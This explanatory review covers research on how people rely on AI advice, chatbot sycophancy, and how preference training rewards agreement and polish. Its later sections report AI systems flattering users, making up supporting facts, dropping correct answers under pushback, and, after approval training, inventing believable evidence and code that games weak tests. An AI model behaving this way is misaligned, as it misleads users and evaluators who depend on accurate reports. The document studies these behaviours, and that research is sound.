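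That experiment measured acceptance by asking participants how likely they were to take the advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, also recorded what participants chose. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine helping to close off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations where the officer might intercept the offenders. The researchers had already interviewed other officers to find out which location police would expect to be right. For the cash machine robbery, officers expected the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomised whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

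The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. These are the averages over 294 responses.

| Recommended location | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one police would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was about 0.4 points higher when the system recommended the expected location, and the explanations had no significant effect. Police officers who trusted a recommendation more were also somewhat more likely to follow it. Even the unexpected recommendations received trust ratings well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

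The choices are harder to interpret than the ratings, because an officer who goes to the location near the motorway after the system recommends it might have gone there anyway. To tell whether the recommendation made a difference, the researchers would have to compare these officers with others who received no recommendation. They collected data from such a group but left it out of the analysis because it didn't suit the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

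In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether officials follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and others that they came from human consultants.

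In the first of three experiments, 11.5% of participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. Most participants in both groups relied on the written evaluation. This supports the objection that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised about doctors and chatbots, since the source of the advice made almost no difference here.

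In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed that teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Moroccan surname | Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens (792) | Algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Citizens (792) | Consultants | 12.9% | 6.2% |
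| Civil servants (1,203) | Algorithm | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Civil servants (1,203) | Consultants | 7.1% | 10.7% |

Among citizens, the overall rates were 12.3% against 8.6%, a difference in the direction that selective adherence predicts. The difference was statistically significant only under a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), which assumes that any effect must run in the predicted direction. Most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, although the gap between the two sources could be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI advice in particular.

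Civil servants did the reverse, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often, at 5.0% against 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authority, partly guided by an algorithm, had falsely accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. Some may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned research programme.

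Some evidence of selective adherence comes from American courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. But Stevenson compared real cases, which may have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

### Pathologists whose errors the AI shared

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice that was close to their own wrong answer, which none of the experiments above did. Their participants were 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task on which experts often disagree because counting every cell would take too long. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a figure from a real AI model,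 which was accurate on about half of them. For half the images in each round, a timer counted down from ten seconds.

The researchers call it false confirmation when an AI error reinforces a person's own. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 55%, and the AI estimates 60%. The pathologist may take the AI's figure as a sign that the first estimate was about right, or even too low, when both estimates are much too high.

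Rosbach and colleagues began with cases where the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each extra percentage point between the AI's figure and the first estimate, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't establish confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's figure, whether or not it agreed with them, would produce the same result.

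They therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to each figure, using cases where both the first and final estimates were wrong. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the experts gave it a weight of 0.60 and their own estimate 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the first group of cases and 3.24 in the second.

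Confirmation bias predicts this result, but the evidence is weaker than the weights suggest. When the first estimate and the advice are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one a person relied on. A simpler measure, similar to the weight of advice, differed much less, at 0.55 for advice close to the first estimate and 0.49 for advice further away. The images in the first group may also have been easier, which could have made the experts more confident and brought their estimates closer to the AI's.

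The figure of 0.61 breaks down into 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure, though they had expected the timer to strengthen the bias. But experts also relied more on the AI's figures in general when short of time, which alone would lower the number. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of weights separately with and without the timer, so it is unclear whether time pressure weakened experts' preference for advice that agreed with them.

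### Agreement as a reason to stop checking

When advice matches a person's answer exactly, it can affect only their confidence or what they do next. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used AI to assess the risk that ear infections would recur. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong assessment when the AI agreed with it. These cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study.

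The doctors were wrong before they saw the AI's advice, so the AI did not cause these errors in the usual sense. Without the advice, however, some of them might have had doubts and looked again. This kind of harm is not included in a count of negative consultations, because no doctor abandoned a correct answer.

Disagreement between a person and an AI shows that at least one of them is wrong. If an accountant calculates a tax bill of £4,000 and a chatbot calculates £5,200, the accountant has a reason to go back over the figures. If both get £4,000 because they overlooked the same change in the law, the accountant will probably file the return. A second opinion that agrees can make it seem reasonable to stop checking. Rosbach and colleagues note that the most common thinking error in medical diagnosis is premature closure, or settling on an answer too early, and that confirmation bias is a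 major cause of it.

### How the two biases combine

Selten and colleagues treat automation bias and confirmation bias as competing theories of what officers will do. The two theories predict different behavior only when the advice contradicts the person's own judgment, and the outcome then depends on whether the advice is right.

| | Advice agrees with the person | Advice disagrees with the person |
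|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Both biases favour accepting it, and the person keeps a right answer. | Automation bias favours accepting it. Confirmation bias favours rejecting it, which would leave the person's error in place. |
| Advice is wrong | Both biases favour accepting it, and the person's error survives. | Confirmation bias favours rejecting it. Automation bias favours accepting it, which could replace a right answer with a wrong one. |

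When people disagree with AI advice, which bias prevails probably depends on how sure they are of their own answer. Participants in the drone simulation had little information to judge by and often deferred to the robot. Bashkirova and Krpan's self-described experts had a diagnosis and reasons for it, and they were the most sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

Confirmation bias can protect people from automation bias, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. A doctor who distrusts every AI diagnosis that differs from their own will avoid being misled by the wrong ones but gain nothing from the right ones. Telling doctors to have more faith in their own judgement would have the same two effects. It would not help when the doctor and the AI make the same error, because the AI has then confirmed the doctor's own judgement.

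Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own judgment isn't always a bias. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 70 right alone, while an AI system gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 56 questions, both are wrong on six, only the AI is right on 24, and only the person is right on 14. When they agree, the shared answer is right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. When they disagree, the AI is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. The person should trust the AI much more when it agrees, as the police officers did, but should still follow it when it disagrees, because rejecting it in those 38 cases would leave the person with 70 right answers instead of 80.

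Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right if the person and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the person correctly answers only five of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, and 65 of the other 80. Their overall scores are unchanged, but they now agree on a wrong answer 15 times instead of six. When they agree, they are right in 65 of 80 cases, or 81%, barely better than the AI's average of 80%. A person who stops checking whenever the AI agrees would miss more than twice as many errors. This could easily happen with a chatbot that has learned a popular misconception from its training text, because many of its users will hold it too.

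### How much an echo should count

In the extreme case, the adviser has no independent view and agrees with whatever the user says. Suppose a man is 70% sure that his rash is an allergy, which is odds of 7 to 3. He asks an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time on such questions, and the adviser also says it is an allergy. The adviser would say this 80% of the time if it were an allergy and 20% of the time if it were not, so by Bayes' rule the man's odds rise fourfold to 28 to 3, or about 90%. If the adviser agreed with whatever he said, its agreement would be equally likely whether or not he was right, and his odds should stay at 7 to 3.

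Now suppose the adviser only repeats what the man says. It would answer "allergy" every time, whether or not he had one, so his odds should stay at 7 to 3.

The man becomes overconfident if he mistakes the second adviser for the first. If he asks three times and treats each echo as a separate opinion from someone who is right 80% of the time, he multiplies his odds by four each time, or by 64 in total.

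| What the man hears | Calculation | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement from one independent adviser | 7/3 × 4 | 90% |
| Any number of echoes, recognised as echoes | 7/3 × 1 | 70% |
| One echo, mistaken for independent advice | 7/3 × 4 | 90% |
| Three echoes, mistaken for independent advice | 7/3 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 99% |

The man has gone from fairly sure to almost certain without learning anything about his rash. The radiologists in Agarwal's study made a milder version of this mistake when they treated an AI prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

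Real chatbots fall somewhere between the two advisers. Suppose one agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 80% of the time. It would agree with the man 90% of the time if he were right and 60% of the time if he were wrong. Its agreement should multiply his odds by only 1.5, raising his confidence from 70% to 78%. If it disagrees, he knows the answer was honest and should give it full weight, so his confidence should fall to 37%. An objection from an adviser who tends to agree is therefore much stronger evidence than approval, but someone with a confirmation bias gives more weight to the approval.

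### What agreeable chatbots do to users' certainty

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly from training. Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a person with no confirmation bias. In their model, a user forms a belief from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot, which then supplies examples that would be typical if the belief were true. The user doesn't know this and treats the examples as a fair sample of the world.

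If many such users start with the same evidence, their average belief does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Suppose the evidence makes one explanation 70% likely and its rival 30% likely, and 70 of 100 users propose the first and 30 the second. Each group receives examples that favour its own explanation. After a long conversation, the split is still 70 to 30, but nearly all the users are now certain, including those who are wrong.

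Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's puzzle in which all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed participants sets of numbers that obeyed the rule, and they stated their best guess at the rule and how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Hidden instructions determined how the chatbot chose the sets for each group.

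| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. They were five times less likely to find the rule than those who saw random numbers, but they became more confident. Another group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People therefore failed mostly because they saw too few examples that could have proved them wrong, rather than because of the praise.

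The puzzle was designed so that examples fitting a narrow guess would mislead participants, who had no other way to test their ideas. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This may have distorted the comparison between the two groups, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 60 points in confidence.

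Much longer conversations may do more harm. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied "delusional spirals", in which people become highly confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot at length. They mention that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases. The title's "ideal Bayesians" are simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

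Each simulated user starts undecided between two answers, one true and one false. In every round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports that opinion, and makes something up if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Very few users became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic.

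Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies in the simulation. Chatbots that could report only true facts misled fewer users, but they still misled some by choosing which facts to report. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were also misled less often. They were most at risk when the chatbot was moderately sycophantic, because they could recognize the sycophancy of one that agreed nearly all the time.

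Real people aren't necessarily vulnerable just because perfect reasoners are, although the researchers argue that they will be. The simulated users have no source of information besides the AI, and they revise their belief after every reply. Real people can ask a friend, and many are too stubborn or inattentive to change their minds so readily, which would slow a spiral.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations of this kind. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, telling one user, for example, that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions. They also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief. The researchers chose these logs because the conversations had gone wrong, so the percentage doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary chats.

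Experiments on more ordinary conversations have produced mixed results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI response to a made-up dispute. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Batista and Griffiths, people who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Batista and Griffiths also cite Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

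Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that these studies reveal little about the effect of using an ordinary chatbot compared with using no chatbot. The first study compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed not to be sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that some models with special instructions affected political attitudes, but they found no effect from standard models.

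In their own experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what the stock market would do. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while others had no chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

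In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% predicted that it would push these people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic reduced the effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

The most likely reason this result differs from Batista and Griffiths' is that the chatbots gave people different information. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot rarely showed participants anything that contradicted their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot favoured the user's side but still mentioned facts and arguments for the other side, and decisions converged more when it mentioned more of them. Users may also have learned to discount flattery, since people who used AI at least once a week converged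 more than those who used it less. However, people can probably give up a leaning on an unfamiliar investment problem more easily than a belief about their marriage or politics, so the result may not extend to such beliefs.

Confidence increased in both experiments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, accuracy also improved slightly on the questions that had correct answers. In the number puzzle, confidence increased even among people whose guesses the chatbot had confirmed and who never found the rule. Flattery may not be necessary for this effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they talked to a chatbot, and the increase did not differ significantly between an objective version and a highly sycophantic one, although users rated the objective version lower for respect.

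## Why models learn to give polished and agreeable answers

In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people did about as badly with an ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm their guesses. Part of the explanation is how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They first train it on example questions with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Most then add preference training, which teaches the model to produce answers that human or automated judges prefer.

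### How preference training works

The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a judge chooses the better one. The judge may be a paid worker, a volunteer or another AI model. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. They use the reward model because paying people to read every practice answer would cost too much. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices.

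To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their wins and losses:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer one point ahead has a 73% chance. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer's score rises with whatever sways judges in its favor, including accuracy if they reward it.

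Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a chatbot is trained on such scores. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score)

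Here *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose judges choose an answer with bullet points over an equally good one without them 55% of the time. The reward model will then score answers with bullet points about 0.2 higher. If the chatbot used them in 30% of its answers before training, it will use them in 54% when *β* is 5 and 76% when *β* is 10. Real training only approximates the formula, but a slight preference among judges can still make the model use a feature much more often.

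### What voters reward in the form of an answer

Compar:IA, a website that the French government opened in 2024, collects choices of this kind. Visitors type any question and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors need no account and are not paid (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

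Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes across 116 models. They added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B + *γ*₁Δ₁ + *γ*₂Δ₂ + …))

The terms *s*A and *s*B are the general strengths of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text, in standard deviations. Each *γ* measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^*γ*. For bold text, *γ* was about 0.174 when fitted with the other formatting features, so one standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning (e^0.174 ≈ 1.19). If two answers would otherwise each have a 50% chance, the one with that much more bold text would win about 54% of the time.

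The table gives the change in the odds for each formatting feature. The last column uses the roughly 127,000 votes for which every measurement was available.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
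| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features overlap. Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone also reflects the effects of the others. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against reading any one figure as that feature's own contribution. In the full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds, which was more than for bold text.

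The data are also observational. Voters may like bold text for its own sake, or better answers may contain more of it. If formatting were only a distraction, a ranking that adjusts for it should agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and also adjusting for length and language lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, though all these differences could be due to chance. The adjustments may have removed some real quality along with the style.

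The votes therefore show which features people prefer in an answer, but not whether those features mislead them. A voter may prefer an answer with headings because it is easier to use, and still judge its accuracy as well as they would without the headings.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had already found in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) that people and AI judges favour long answers, bold text and lists. In votes from Chatbot Arena, an older site that works like Compar:IA, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. In a set of choices made by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. GPT-4's preferences for formatting were generally stronger than people's, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

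Zhang and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, which the Compar:IA votes can't replace, but only on AI judges. They took answers with a feature such as bold text or a list, made copies without it, and asked the judges to compare the two. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time.

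To see how easily such a preference enters a reward model, the researchers first removed all examples containing the feature from the training data. A reward model trained on the remaining data still chose bold text 57.5% of the time. The researchers then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text and the other did not. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 88.0%. The same share of list examples raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. Chatbots trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than before, and so did a chatbot whose reward model had seen no added examples. However, the added pairs always favoured the feature, so they were a more consistent signal than ordinary votes.

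### Why judges reward agreement

Judges can reward agreement just as they reward bold text. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its correct answers.

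Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how well each feature predicted the human judge's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and judges also favored truthful answers.

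Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a judge might prefer agreement. An agreeable answer may feel kinder, even to a judge who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the judge may share the belief and favour an answer that confirms it, which is confirmation bias at the training stage. If the second reason matters, the preference should be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, as they do on Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

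Agreement is also often correct, so a judge who rewards it may be rewarding a good answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets, measuring how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
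|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. A model could still learn from those cases to agree with users in general. The datasets differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer to such claims won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. It lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment, which recruited judges in five countries to study differences in values. This difference fits Shapira's conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

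Reward models inherit an inconsistent preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues gave several reward models questions in which the user stated a false belief, along with 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Some reward models are much worse than others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models abandoned a correct choice for a wrong answer the user suggested. The rates ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the reward model and the set of questions.

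Replacing human judges with AI does not automatically remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 qualities likely to make a model agree inappropriately. A small Llama model trained on criteria that favoured these qualities did so in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

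### Preference training is not the only cause

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy measured in three open models was present before preference training, which suggests that preference training is not its main source. The models' developers had released a version from each stage of training, and the study compared these versions on three tests of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the model after supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the score that it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

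One of the tests measures how often a model's advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. On this test, the model Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 74.5% after it and 73.7% after preference training. But larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Human preferences may therefore have influenced Tülu 3 indirectly, through the example answers it learned to copy.

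In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only learned to predict text already did this, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. This makes sense for a text predictor, since a professor's answer in a document is more likely to be right.

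The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text predictors mostly kept their correct answers. The released models, which had been trained further, abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. Preference training was not always responsible for this either. In Tülu 3, the behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and weakened after preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

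The two studies conflict on this second behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that text predictors often gave up correct answers too. Their simulated users gave arguments and citations as well as objecting, which may explain much of the difference. Both studies relied mainly on small models, because few developers release versions from between the training stages. They therefore do not rule out a larger role for preference training in commercial chatbots. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and Shapira and colleagues cite reports attributing the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

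### How sycophantic current models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The share of replies that wrongly endorsed a claim or left it unchallenged ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the messages were designed to draw out such replies, the rates don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have all since released newer ones.

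Many chatbots now remember facts about their users. When the researchers put a short profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 14.0% when users seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when they did not.

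Sycophancy rates from different tests are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised researchers for not asking how people perceive it. The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. In Yang's study, the final version of SmolLM3 scored 43% on giving up correct answers, 75% on validating users and similar behaviour, and 92% on agreeing with users' opinions. The tests also have different baselines, since a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50% on the last one.

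### When training for approval makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They trained another model to write computer programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

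The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
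| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, although the models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators put in at least as much effort, since the readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On the reading task, the trained model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, its faulty code was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Models trained to be correct misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

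The time limit probably made the effect larger. A passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small and from 2023, and Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time or expertise.

Unlike the voters on Compar:IA, these evaluators were trying to judge whether answers were correct, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Their mistakes are therefore evidence that training for approval can mislead people as well as please them. But training changed the models' evidence, arguments and code as well as their style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of polish from that of better arguments for wrong answers.

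## What length, layout, explanations and citations do to a reader's judgement

Researchers have to show people answers that differ in one feature, and record what those people believe, to find out what that feature does. They have done this for length, explanations and citations, but most of the evidence on headings, bullet points and bold text comes from votes and correlations.

### Why polish can pass for care

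Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, argue that readers who don't make the effort to test an explanation, or lack the expertise, judge it by surface cues such as fluency. They cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content, or content that experts judged irrelevant.

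Judging a report by its polish makes some sense when a person wrote it, because polish takes work. Suppose a manager knows that 80% of careful reports are neat, but only 20% of careless ones are. By Bayes' rule, seeing a neat report quadruples the odds that its author took care. If a chatbot now drafts all the reports, and 98% are neat whether or not anyone checked the facts, neatness leaves the odds unchanged. A manager who keeps applying the old rule will trust unchecked reports as if someone had worked hard on them.

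Presentation can affect people's opinion of a text even when it has no bearing on the content. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing with AI tools whose text appeared slowly, at medium speed, fast, backwards or in random order. Participants found the medium speed, slightly faster than most people read, the most comfortable and rated its text highest for quality. They found tools that wrote backwards or in random order less trustworthy. However, participants were judging stories and business writing rather than facts, and the researchers found no effect on their willingness to adopt a tool.

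*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested the effect of wording with two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Some people read the originals, and others read versions that AI systems had passed from one to another about 100 times. Readers rated the AI versions between 0.5 and 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Their intentions to act did not follow the same pattern, so a text that sounds more authoritative may not change decisions as much as it changes credibility ratings. Repeated rewriting can also change what a text claims, so smoother prose may not explain the whole effect.

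The reasons readers give can be misleading too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a language model had edited, compared with 27–28% each for abstracts written entirely by people or entirely by a model. Some praised the edited abstracts' clearer organisation. But the preference came from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Those who had to guess showed no significant preference. The participants who knew may have liked the idea of a human author with AI help more than the prose itself.

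### How one answer can feed both biases

A tenant believes her landlord has 14 days to return her deposit. She asks a chatbot whether she is right, and it wrongly says yes. If the whole answer is "Yes, 14 days", she has little to go on and may look up the rule. A longer answer might have a heading such as "Your legal position", the deadline in bold, several reasons and a link to a statute.

Each addition could increase automation bias by making the advice seem more authoritative. The length makes it look thorough, the layout resembles a solicitor's letter, the reasons suggest that someone has thought the matter through, and the link suggests that someone has looked up the law. The tenant may therefore feel that the advice has already been checked.

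The same additions could feed confirmation bias by giving her a ready-made case for what she already thought. She now has several arguments instead of one, a sentence in bold to quote, and a statute to cite in her letter to the landlord. Nothing in the answer prompts her to look for evidence against her view.

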